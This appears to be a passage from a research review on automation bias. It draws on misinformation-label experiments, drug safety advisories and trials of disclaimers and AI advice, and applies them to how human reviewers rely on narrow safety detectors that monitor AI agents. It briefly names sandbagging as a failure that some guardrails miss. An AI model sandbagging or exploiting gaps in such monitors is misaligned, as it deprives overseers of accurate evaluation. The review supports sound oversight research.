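### Unlabelled items that seem to have passed a check

Misinformation researchers have tested how people interpret the absence of a warning more directly than radiologists have. Fact-checkers can check only a fraction of the false stories online, so a story without a warning may be true or just unchecked. If warnings on some stories make the others more believable, this is called an implied truth effect.

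Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, first tested this with 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a tag saying fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Of the participants asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said someone had checked and verified the headline.

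The effects were larger in a second experiment with 1,568 people. Three quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp, and participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline.

- Without any stamps, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines.
- With the stamps, the figure fell to 16.1% for stamped false headlines and rose to 36.2% for unstamped ones.
- When the researchers also stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", the extra willingness to share unstamped headlines disappeared and slightly reversed.

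The third result supports the explanation that people had taken the lack of a warning as approval. Once true headlines were stamped too, readers could tell that a headline with no stamp had not been checked. A detector's display could make the same distinction by labeling outputs it had checked and found clear separately from those it had not checked, instead of leaving both blank.

Warnings still did more good than harm in this experiment. Average willingness to share false headlines, stamped and unstamped, fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If the two effects stayed the same size at any level of coverage, warnings would increase the sharing of false headlines only when fewer than about 32% of them were stamped. The effects would probably change with coverage, though, since people who see few warnings have less reason to think that anyone has checked the other headlines.

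It was also reasonable for participants to trust unstamped headlines somewhat more. After some false headlines were stamped, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with 16 of all 32. Pennycook and colleagues show with a formal model that a perfectly rational reader would make this inference. Similarly, a reviewer who sees no flag from a narrow detector can reasonably be somewhat reassured about the failures it looks for, but has almost no reason to be reassured about others.

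Labels on AI-made images are a closer parallel to a narrow detector, because an "AI-generated" label indicates an image's origin, while most readers care about whether the post is true. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each post paired a real or AI-made image with a true or false claim, and participants said which claims they believed. Those in the labelling groups knew that the platform used its labels to flag AI-generated images.

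With the labels, participants correctly judged false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time, up from 82.1%. But they also became more likely to disbelieve true claims with AI-made images and to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. When the researchers left some AI-made images unlabelled, participants more often believed the false claims that went with those images.

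Real photographs can mislead if someone crops them or presents them as pictures of another event, but no accurate AI label would flag them because this kind of failure is outside a detector's scope. The label worked as intended and its wording was precise, yet some people still treated its absence as a sign of truth.

Another possible explanation, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, is that the labels made people watch for AI fakery and forget about older kinds of deception. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters for detector design because a "not checked" mark might correct a mistaken belief about what a missing label means, but wouldn't necessarily make people watch for older kinds of deception again. Koltermann's institute article about the study, *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (2026), quotes Höltervennhoff as saying that people become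 "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate".

Later experiments have found small effects on unlabelled images, or none overall. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users six real and six AI-made images and labelled three of the AI-made ones for some participants. Labels lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations, and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.057. The rise was clear only for real photographs, where the extra trust was deserved. For unlabelled AI-made images, it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" did not have detectably different effects on the labelled images, which suggests that people treated both as a general warning.

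A much larger project, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, tested 11,044 people on political news posts. As before, labelling only some of the AI-made images made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and labels reduced belief in true claims.

By contrast, *It Works When It Works* found that labelling had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI-made images. According to its analysis, two opposite reactions cancelled out. People took a missing label as a sign that a person had made the image, but seeing labels elsewhere also made them more suspicious of images in general. These reactions may not cancel out with a safety tool that rarely flags anything. Its users get few reminders that something might be wrong, so they may become less suspicious but still feel reassured when nothing is flagged.

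Participants in these experiments were members of the public judging posts quickly, with nothing at stake. Someone paid to review an AI agent's actions has more reason to be careful, but may also see thousands of unflagged actions for every flagged one. The experiments on labels make it plausible that such a reviewer would take a missing flag as a sign that an action is generally safe, but they don't show how often this would happen or how many failures the reviewer would miss as a result.

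## Whether official warnings and restrictions change practice

When users read too much into the absence of an alert from a detector, its maker or a regulator can write to correct them. The FDA did this for stroke software in 2022, but nobody appears to have measured whether doctors then behaved differently. The evidence is better for medicines, because regulators often issue safety notices about drugs already on sale, and prescription records show what doctors did next.

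### Measuring the effect of a notice

Use of a drug may already be falling when a regulator warns about it. A plain before-and-after comparison would then credit the warning with a fall that was coming anyway. To avoid this, researchers use an interrupted time series. They fit a line to monthly prescriptions before the warning, extend it to predict use afterwards, and measure how far actual use departs from the prediction. In the better studies they repeat the calculation for a country whose regulator issued no warning, and subtract the result:

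effect = percentage gap between actual and predicted use in the warned country − the same gap in the control country.

Suppose doctors wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month before a warning, and the trend pointed to an average of 900 a month over the following year. If they wrote 810, use was 10% below the prediction. If use in the control country was 3% below its own prediction, the estimated effect of the warning is a fall of 7 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a fall of 19%.

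Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, applied this method to 24 notices from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US. They used data from the two years before each notice and the 11 months after it. They found no suitable control country for ten of the notices, so they used an earlier period as the control instead.

The method assumes that doctors learned of the danger when the regulator announced it, but often they had already heard. *Utilisation trends of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone in Australia* reports that use of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone was falling there before the national regulator warned about it in December 2007, apparently because doctors had seen the research and the foreign warnings. An early fall lowers the predicted trend, which makes the warning's effect look smaller than it was. News coverage that coincides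 with a notice makes the notice's effect look larger, because the method can't separate the two.

### Fast, slow and absent responses

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) reviewed 49 studies of FDA drug warnings, and a third of the studies concerned antidepressants. The full review was published in 2012. Responses to the warnings depended heavily on what the FDA had asked for. The examples in the table come from UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), a summary by one of the institutions involved.

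| What the FDA advised | Usual response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General caution about a serious harm | Varied widely | Patients moved from rosiglitazone to other diabetes drugs |
| Avoid the drug in one group of patients | Use fell in that group and in others | Warnings about antidepressants for children also cut use by adults |
| Do not combine two drugs | Gradual fall, often after repeated warnings | Cisapride, a heartburn drug |
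| Test or monitor patients more | No large or lasting change | No more glucose tests for patients on antipsychotics |

Cisapride could cause dangerous heart rhythms in patients who also took certain antibiotics or antifungals. The FDA first warned about this in February 1995. Guo, Jones and colleagues (2000), in *DRUG UTILIZATION OF CISAPRIDE AND CONTRAINDICATED DRUGS*, followed 38,757 patients and measured how often a cisapride prescription overlapped with one for a contraindicated drug. The first alert had no clear effect. The share of overlapping prescriptions fell by 15% after the second alert, in October 1995, but large changes came only after the third, in June 1998, when the share fell by a further 30%.

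By another measure, even the third alert barely changed prescribing. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action* describes a study of cisapride users in three US health programmes. In the year before June 1998, 26%, 30% and 60% of users in the three programmes had some reason not to take the drug. In the following year, the figures were 24%, 28% and 58%.

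The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only about 3.7% of the prescriptions in Guo's data overlapped with a forbidden drug, so a 30% cut in those overlaps removes roughly one prescription in a hundred. The second study also counted patients whose other illnesses made cisapride dangerous. A pharmacist may know nothing of those illnesses but can notice two clashing drugs, and the same pharmacy had dispensed both in 97% of Guo's overlapping cases.

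Warnings seem to affect decisions to start a treatment more than decisions to continue one. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning, its strongest kind, about possible psychiatric effects of the asthma drug montelukast. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, found that the rate at which patients started the drug immediately fell by nearly 30%, from 5.8 to about 4.1 a month per 1,000 patients not already taking it. The share of asthma patients taking it fell by only about 5% by the end of 2022. Patients who had taken montelukast without trouble had a reason to continue, and some had few alternatives. The pandemic began in the same month, but use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising, which makes the warning the more likely cause.

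Regulators also find it hard to change the treatment of one group without affecting everyone else. In 2011 Australia's regulator issued a notice about pioglitazone, a diabetes drug linked to bladder cancer, noting that men were at higher risk, while the UK's regulator urged care with older patients. Kemp-Casey, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, found that use fell across the population, with no particular change in the groups each regulator had singled out. Dusetzina's review suggests a reason. Patients and doctors were largely unaware of the specific recommendations, so they may have learned that a drug was dangerous but not which patients were most at risk.

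### Two reviews with different answers

In *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (2020), Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues reanalysed published data on UK notices about medicine risks. When the regulator had restricted or changed a drug's authorised uses, prescribing moved 34% in the intended direction within a year. When it had only asked doctors to "be aware" of a risk, the change was 11%. This looks like good evidence for giving specific instructions.

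Morrow and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Use fell by an average of 5.8% across the 20 notices in their sample that did not concern doses. The effect of notices with explicit prescribing advice did not differ significantly from that of the rest.

| | Weatherburn and colleagues | Morrow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose notices | Someone had published a study of the notice | Set rules, applied mainly to regulators' own lists |
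| Range of drugs | 26 of 40 studies covered four drug classes | 24 drugs from 19 classes |
| What they measured | Change 12 months after the notice | Average change over 11 months |
| Stronger advice (95% interval) | Restricted or changed use: 34% (12% to 55%) | Explicit prescribing advice: 11.1% fall (5.0% to 17.3%) |
| Weaker advice (95% interval) | "Be aware": 11% (8% to 15%) | No such advice: 4.0% fall (10.5% fall to 2.4% rise) |

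Part of the disagreement arises because the comparison is between different things. Morrow's "prescribing advice" includes mild requests, such as considering a risk when choosing a treatment. Only one notice in the sample, on the antifungal ketoconazole, greatly narrowed a drug's authorised use. Ketoconazole prescriptions were 26% below the prediction, before any adjustment for a control. That reduction is well within Weatherburn's range for restrictions.

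Morrow's comparison was also too small to settle whether advice matters, because only five of the 20 notices contained relevant advice. The published intervals imply that advice made the fall about 7 points larger, with a plausible range from 2 points smaller to 16 points larger. The same calculation for Weatherburn's two categories gives 23 points, with a range from about 1 to 45. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with explicit restrictions adding about 10 points, but neither gives a precise estimate.

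Selection probably matters more in the remaining gap, between 11% and 4% for the weaker notices. Researchers tend to study warnings that attracted wide attention, such as the UK's 1995 "pill scare" over oral contraceptives, and journals may prefer papers that report an effect. Weatherburn and colleagues acknowledge possible publication bias, and considered the studies at high risk of bias because other events could have caused the changes. Morrow's team avoided publication bias by working from prescription records, but excluded notices that came within six months of another intervention, such as a second notice about the same drug. Their average therefore describes a notice sent more or less in isolation, and repetition is one of the factors Dusetzina's review associates with larger effects.

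Timing could account for some of the rest, because a fall that builds steadily over a year is nearly twice as large at the end of the year as its average over the year. The control countries account for almost none of it, since Morrow's average would have been 6.0% without them instead of 5.8%.

Morrow's figure is the better forecast for a typical notice that nobody follows up, though results varied widely around that average. Before adjustment for controls, they ranged from a 29% fall for pioglitazone to a 5.5% rise for methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders. After adjustment, eight of the 20 notices preceded a fall of more than 5%.

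How a notice reaches people may also matter. In Weatherburn's data, restrictions announced in letters to individual health professionals were associated with a 42% change, compared with 17% for those announced in a drug bulletin. But regulators may save letters for the most serious dangers, which would produce a gap even if doctors read letters and bulletins equally carefully.

A safety notice can change prescribing without achieving its purpose. After the FDA advised lower doses of the sleeping pill zolpidem in 2013, doctors shifted to weaker pills but prescribed larger quantities, and the total amount dispensed rose by about 18% relative to the control period.

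### Warnings against off-label use

Most of these notices concerned newly discovered harms. Letters from Spain's medicines agency are a closer parallel to warnings against using a narrow detector beyond its validated scope, because they specifically asked doctors to keep to a drug's authorised use.

Fast-acting fentanyl is a powerful opioid that Spain authorises for sudden bursts of cancer pain in patients already on long-term pain treatment. Doctors also prescribed it widely for other pain. In the Valencia region, health authorities tried three measures in turn, which García-Sempere, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*, compared:

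- In early 2016 pharmacists spent ten weeks contacting doctors about individual patients. Prescriptions for non-cancer pain had been rising by about five a week. They dropped immediately by about 190 a week and then drifted down by two a week.
- A second review in October 2017 added obstacles. Doctors who wanted to continue off-label treatment had to fill in extra forms and obtain the patient's informed consent. Prescriptions began falling by about 25 a week.
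- In February 2018, after that review had ended, the national agency sent its warning letter. Prescriptions stopped falling and rose slightly.

The letter is unlikely to have caused the rise, which García-Sempere and colleagues attribute mainly to a rebound after the second review ended. In their account, the letter had no effect of its own. The obstacles worked better than the letter, but only while they were in place.

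Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022*, tracked consumption after the same letter in the Canary Islands province that includes Tenerife. Consumption stayed roughly flat for more than a year. It started to fall in April 2019, when the regional prescribing system began requiring doctors to link each new prescription to an authorised use. It fell faster after July 2021, when Spain's health ministry began requiring approval before pharmacies could dispense new treatments. Over the whole period, annual consumption dropped by 55% in the province and 34% nationally.

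This evidence is weaker than it looks because Pozuelo and colleagues had almost no data from before the letter. National use had more than doubled between 2010 and 2016, so flat use afterwards could mean that the letter had slowed the growth. Their records also covered all sales of the drug without the patients' diagnoses, so they cannot show how much of the fall was in off-label use.

A third Spanish case, from Galicia, concerns flutamide, a prostate cancer drug that some doctors gave to women for acne or unwanted hair. In April 2017 the national agency warned that it could damage women's livers. The next month the region's public health service suspended women's electronic prescriptions and sent each prescriber a message, though doctors could reactivate the prescriptions. *Impact of a health alert and its implementation on flutamide prescriptions* (Vázquez-Mourelle, Carracedo-Martínez and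 Figueiras, 2020) reports an immediate fall in women's use in the public service, of 49% according to the abstract and 34% according to the results. Women's use did not change significantly in private care, where doctors had the warning but prescriptions were not suspended.

They take this as a sign that the suspension caused most of the fall in the public service. It may have, but the private figures combine men and women and are too imprecise to rule out an equally large fall. The system also sent only an estimated 30 messages, of which doctors overrode 13.

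### Restrictions by insurers and regulators

Insurers can restrict a drug's use after a warning by refusing to pay for it or by requiring doctors to get approval first. US insurers have done this unevenly. *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes* (Dhruva, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2017) examined ten boxed warnings about deadly or heart-related risks, all for drugs with a safer alternative. Within two years, Medicare insurers had on average tightened coverage after five of the warnings and loosened it after one. For seven of the ten, most plans still paid for the drug without restriction.

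One of the ten concerned off-label use. Many people took quinine, a malaria drug, for leg cramps, and in 2009 the FDA warned that this could cause life-threatening blood reactions. Two years later, 41% of the plans still covered it without any check. The FDA also restricted propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug, to patients who could not tolerate the main alternative. Every plan had covered it without restrictions before the warning, and coverage did not change significantly afterwards. Insurers could have required approval and checked that patients met this condition. Dhruva and colleagues looked only at coverage, so their results do not show how many patients received either drug.

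Use of a drug tends to fall when insurers require approval for it, sometimes with unwanted effects. *Interventions designed to improve the quality and efficiency of medication use*, a review of US managed care, cites a health plan that significantly reduced use of COX-2 inhibitors, a group of painkillers, by requiring approval. In another study in the same review, a similar rule led to more hospital and emergency visits.

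The strongest obstacle regulators can impose is taking a drug off the market. In Weatherburn's data, prescribing fell by an average of 78% within a year of withdrawal, though one of the withdrawals was gradual. A milder obstacle is a compulsory safety test. For years the FDA required liver tests for patients on ambrisentan, which treats high blood pressure in the lungs. Testing declined after the FDA dropped both the requirement and the boxed warning in 2011, according to *Removing the FDA’s Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement*, but it remained high, possibly because doctors had formed the habit. By contrast, Dusetzina's review found no large or lasting response when the FDA only recommended extra tests for other drugs.

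Restrictions have a better record of changing practice than warnings do, but no randomised trial has compared the two. Authorities usually add restrictions after a warning has had too little effect, so some of the change that follows may be due to the earlier warning.

### How far this applies to detectors

None of these studies covers a detector. Dusetzina's review excluded medical devices, and the newer work on montelukast and fentanyl is about drugs. No comparable study of a device label or safety letter seems to exist, even from 2025 or 2026.

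Following a scope notice also requires a different kind of change from following a drug warning. A doctor who accepts a warning about a drug's harms can usually prescribe something else, but a reviewer who learns that a guardrail does not cover agent logs should often keep using it and also read the logs more carefully. That is closer to extra monitoring, the type of advice with the poorest results in Dusetzina's review. Average falls of 6% or 34% in prescribing don't show how much more carefully a reviewer would read. If anything, the comparison suggests that a scope notice would change practice less than a drug warning does.

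The spillover findings suggest that there is also a danger of users losing confidence in the tool altogether. After FDA warnings about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, its use in Medicaid fell by 38%. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* raises the possibility that this decline harmed public health. A detector's users could overreact similarly. In the worked example, fewer failures got through with the detector and a moderately distracted reviewer than with an attentive reviewer alone, so a team that abandoned the tool after reading about its limits could well be worse off. A scope notice should therefore state both what the detector still does well and what it misses.

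The montelukast result suggests explaining a detector's scope when a team first adopts it, because teams that have relied on the detector's all-clear for a year may be as slow to change as patients already taking the drug. This analogy needs testing, since a patient who feels well has evidence that the medicine suits them, while a team that has seen no failures may have missed them.

Such obstacles would carry over only partly to the detector. The fentanyl results give some support to the delegates at the UK regulator's workshop who preferred built-in limits to disclaimers, but such limits do not stop users from reading too much into a clear result. The nearest equivalent to an insurer's approval would be a release procedure that requires evidence of a separate check for each failure type the detector does not cover. The Spanish cases suggest that some people would override this rule and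 that its effect might fade if the company stopped enforcing it.

Developers could measure this more easily than drug regulators can. A company that runs a guardrail often has records of how long reviewers spend on outputs the guardrail has cleared. It could also plant failures from outside the guardrail's scope and count how many the reviewers catch each week. If it changed the scope notice for one team and left another team's notice alone, it would have an interrupted time series with a control group. Unlike a regulator, it could make the change on a randomly chosen date, so outside news would be unlikely to coincide with it.

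## Experiments on telling users what a tool cannot do

Researchers have run randomised experiments with chatbots and medical AI that are much like the one a guardrail developer could run. They vary what people read about a tool, or what people must do before using its advice, and count how often people follow the advice when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides such measures into those that push users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand the system and its reliability. A scope statement belongs to the second group.

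Most of these experiments concern the limits of a tool's accuracy rather than its scope, and the two call for different responses. A doctor who learns that a stroke tool misses one blockage in eight can treat all of its clear results with a little more caution. But if the tool does not examine the smaller arteries, the doctor has to check those arteries unaided and can go on trusting it elsewhere. Making users slightly more sceptical of every result could therefore help with limited accuracy but do little about limited scope.

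The participants in these experiments are often unlike the people who use safety tools. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that 45% of studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About a third simulated the AI instead of using a real system.

### General disclaimers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best test of a plain disclaimer. The researchers gave 400 US crowdworkers two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose beans they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time. One randomly chosen group saw a reminder under every piece of advice that they should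 verify it, because the chatbot might not have the full context. A second group saw the model's most uncertain words highlighted in red and pink. A third saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it.

Bo and colleagues counted only the cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer, because only then did the participant have to choose between the two.

| Logic questions | Took the advice when it was right | Took the advice when it was wrong |
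|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

The group shown the one-sentence disclaimer was the only one that did better than the plain-advice group in both columns. But this result rests on about 175 decisions in each group, and the fall from 56% to 44% was borderline significant. The ratio between the two columns improved significantly (P = 0.04), but the team tested three interventions on two tasks, so one result of that size could easily be chance. Participants' final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

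For the jars, the disclaimer's main effect was to reduce the share of people who adopted bad estimates wholesale, from 32% to 21%. Adoption of good estimates also fell, from 47% to 39%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The disclaimer was a request to check the chatbot's answers, with no error rate or list of things the chatbot could not do. Anyone can check the answer to a logic question by rereading the passage, but a reviewer who sees "please verify" under a guardrail's verdict on a long agent log has much less idea where to start.

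A survey of health advice produced less encouraging results, but its design makes it weak evidence about disclaimers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Seven of the replies had a disclaimer. For those seven, the share of participants who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%. The share was about as high for some replies without a disclaimer. The survey also measured only what participants said they would do about imaginary symptoms.

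The replies differed in much more than the disclaimer. In one, the chatbot told a user with worsening heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Of the participants, 89% wanted a second opinion on that reply, but 77% also thought the advice was inaccurate, so the advice itself may have alarmed them. Only one of the five inaccurate replies had a disclaimer. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone saw the replies in the same order.

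Participants in that survey barely noticed hedged wording. They rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a seven-point scale, and accurate replies averaged 5.4 when written confidently and 5.3 when written tentatively. A developer who writes that a guardrail "may not detect all issues" relies on the same sort of hedge. A disclaimer that named the issues would be harder to overlook, but Denecke and Gabarron did not test one.

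### Accuracy figures

Telling people how accurate a system is can make them rely on it more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises several earlier studies that found this, and others in which conveying uncertainty reduced reliance. More reliance is fine if the accuracy figure applies to the case at hand, but with a narrow detector it often doesn't. A reviewer who sees "95% accurate" beside a verdict may apply the figure to every failure, like the overconfident user in the worked example.

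An experiment on chest X-rays shows how little an overall performance figure protects people from a tool's errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the radiologists also saw verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from an AI program. The researchers had written the verdicts themselves and made 12 of them wrong. They told the radiologists, truthfully, that the program's AUROC was above 0.85.

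| Session | Cancers the AI called normal: share missed | Healthy X-rays the AI called abnormal: share sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Every session with AI included the accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show whether radiologists would have done even worse without it. The figure, an AUROC, was also hard to use. Four of the 41 X-rays that the simulated AI called normal showed cancer, so "About one in ten of its normal results is wrong" would have been a more practical warning. In other settings, a tool's maker could calculate the equivalent rate from the tool's test results if it knew how common the disease was.

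None of these experiments gave people separate accuracy figures for different types of case, although this is the information that matters most about a narrow tool. Researchers could test the effect of doing so with the stroke software that Kunst et al. evaluated. They could show one group of doctors its sensitivity for the arteries where it works best, show another group both that figure and the lower one for all large arteries, and count how many blockages each group missed in the smaller arteries.

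Model cards contain this sort of information, but a reader may not change any decision because of it. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* examined how radiologists used AI to assess lung nodules on CT scans. The radiologists gave follow-up advice before and after seeing the AI's results, in 140 assessments of seven scans. They changed their advice in only 12, and the number of correct answers rose from 94 to 100. When an AI changes so few decisions, better information about it can do little to improve them. A card might matter more earlier, when a hospital or developer is choosing which tool to buy or install.

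### A claim about radiologists who had been warned

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review for sonographers, is much more pessimistic about disclosure. It says that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. If this is right, an explicit warning would be close to useless.

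The source cited for the claim is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), but its experiment did not include such a warning. The 265 participants, 138 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine, diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays accompanied by written advice, which was wrong for two of the patients. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI model whose record was "on par with experts in the field", and others that it came from an experienced radiologist with the same record. Human experts had prepared all of it.

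So the physicians in the AI group had been told that the system was very good. Across both supposed sources of the advice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected the wrong advice every time. The experiment is evidence of how readily physicians accept advice they have reason to trust, but it leaves open whether a warning would have helped, so it does not prove that warnings fail.

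The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the supposed source did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Similarly, a company that rewrote its scope statement could survey its reviewers, find that they trusted the detector less, and conclude that the new wording worked. The reviewers could still be making the same decisions as before.

### Training before use

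Training could cover a tool's limits in more detail than a label can. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the one randomised trial with trained physicians, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

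Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only three of their six cases contained errors, so if the errors did not affect how they handled the other three, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about 28 points.

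As Sánchez points out, the trial had no group of untrained physicians, so we can't tell how much the training helped. The trained physicians still did worse on the flawed cases, but untrained physicians might have lost 28 points or 40. General experience with AI doesn't seem to help much. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answering multiple-choice science questions followed wrong advice between 27% and 30% of the time, regardless of how often they used AI.

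Physicians can learn from a course on language models to expect mistakes, but not which of six cases contains one. Training reviewers to use a narrow detector is easier, because the types of failure it doesn't cover are the same every day. Reviewers can learn, for example, that a guardrail doesn't check for sandbagging.

Gaube and colleagues suggest introducing users to a tool with test cases chosen to show its strengths and weaknesses. For a detector, these should include cases outside its scope that it gets wrong. Reviewers would then see it clear a transcript they know is bad, an error they would rarely notice in normal work. This is still a proposal, and the physicians in their experiment received no such introduction.

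### Signals at the moment of use

Reviewers may forget a training course before they need it, which is a reason to put the warning beside the result it applies to. The crowdworker experiment did this by highlighting words in the advice. The highlighting cut the share of participants who took wrong advice on the logic questions from 56% to 38%, a larger fall than the disclaimer produced, but people also took less of the good advice. It marked words the model had predicted with low confidence, which can happen when a correct answer could be phrased in several ways, but participants knew only that the colours meant uncertainty.

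*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface features and found that showing the AI's confidence helped users rely less on the AI when it was wrong. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and Pham and colleagues found that guardrails' stated confidence was unreliable. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that only some ways of conveying uncertainty have helped in recent studies.

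The same paper reports its own large experiment on how people use a chatbot's explanations and sources. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources, and they can tell from a contradiction that something is wrong, but a smooth explanation alone gives them neither kind of help.

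*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez adds that most explanations of this type are approximations computed after the AI has produced its result, and that two methods can explain the same result in contradictory ways. With narrow tools, explanations are also less useful when a detector clears an output than when it flags one, because there is usually no suspicious passage to point to.

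Drawing attention to important text may not be enough to correct users' trust in a tool. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* reports two randomised experiments, the first with students and the second with online workers, on people who had learned to depend on an AI for health information. Highlighting key passages did not correct their distorted trust, even when the researchers increased the number of highlights from three to six. The experiments measured trust, so they don't show what these people would have done about their health.

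*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) comes closest to testing a "not assessed" label. Clinicians read about simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once, and decided which of three conditions to treat. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. In one version of the task, the system withheld potentially harmful predictions and showed a notice that it had abstained on those conditions, leaving the clinician to decide on them alone.

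This reduced the overall harm from wrong predictions, but it also led clinicians to undertreat, so more patients went without a treatment they needed. The researchers had assumed a mechanism that could identify the potentially harmful predictions, which a real system could do only imperfectly.

Readers in the headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues only had to withhold belief from an unchecked headline, which was easier than the clinicians' task of making a diagnosis that the AI had declined to make. The clinicians may have treated the abstention as a weak sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions for which they had a prediction. Both explanations are guesses, since the clinicians' experiment was about how abstention affects treatment.

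An AI reviewer who sees "sandbagging: not assessed" is in the same position as the clinicians, and will probably need either instructions on how to look for sandbagging or a colleague assigned to do it.

In the X-ray experiment, radiologists saw outlines around suspicious areas only when the AI called an X-ray abnormal. Yet with the outlines, they also missed fewer of the cancers the AI had called normal, 20.7% instead of 33.0%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the outlines saved effort on the flagged X-rays and left more attention for the rest. If so, narrow detectors might bring the same benefit, since they can also show where they found a problem. However, each percentage rests on 20 readings, five radiologists times four cancers, so the difference is only two or three readings. Every radiologist also did the session with outlines last, when they were seeing the same X-rays for the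 fourth time.

### Required steps and records

A designer can add a step that users must complete before they accept a result, instead of telling them about a limit. The crowdworkers who had to work out an implied answer took wrong advice on the logic questions 37% of the time, compared with 56% for those who were given the answer directly. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research that also had success with delays and with interfaces that removed the direct recommendation.

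Designers could most easily copy the step of having users answer before they see any advice. Every group in the crowdworker experiment did this, so the experiment does not measure how much it helps. It clearly isn't sufficient, because people in the plain-advice group still dropped their own answer for a wrong one more than half the time. The disclaimer might also work differently on people who read the advice first and have no answer of their own to defend.

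Other steps have done little to stop people from following wrong advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, people followed wrong advice 34.8% of the time when they had to report how much they trusted the assistant and 37.2% when they did not. In *Engaging with AI*, reflective questions led users to think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but users still tended to follow the suggestions when they were wrong. An approval form for releasing a model could fail in the same way if staff only had to tick a box saying they had considered the detector's limits. By contrast, the crowdworkers given an implied answer had to do some reasoning before they could use the advice.

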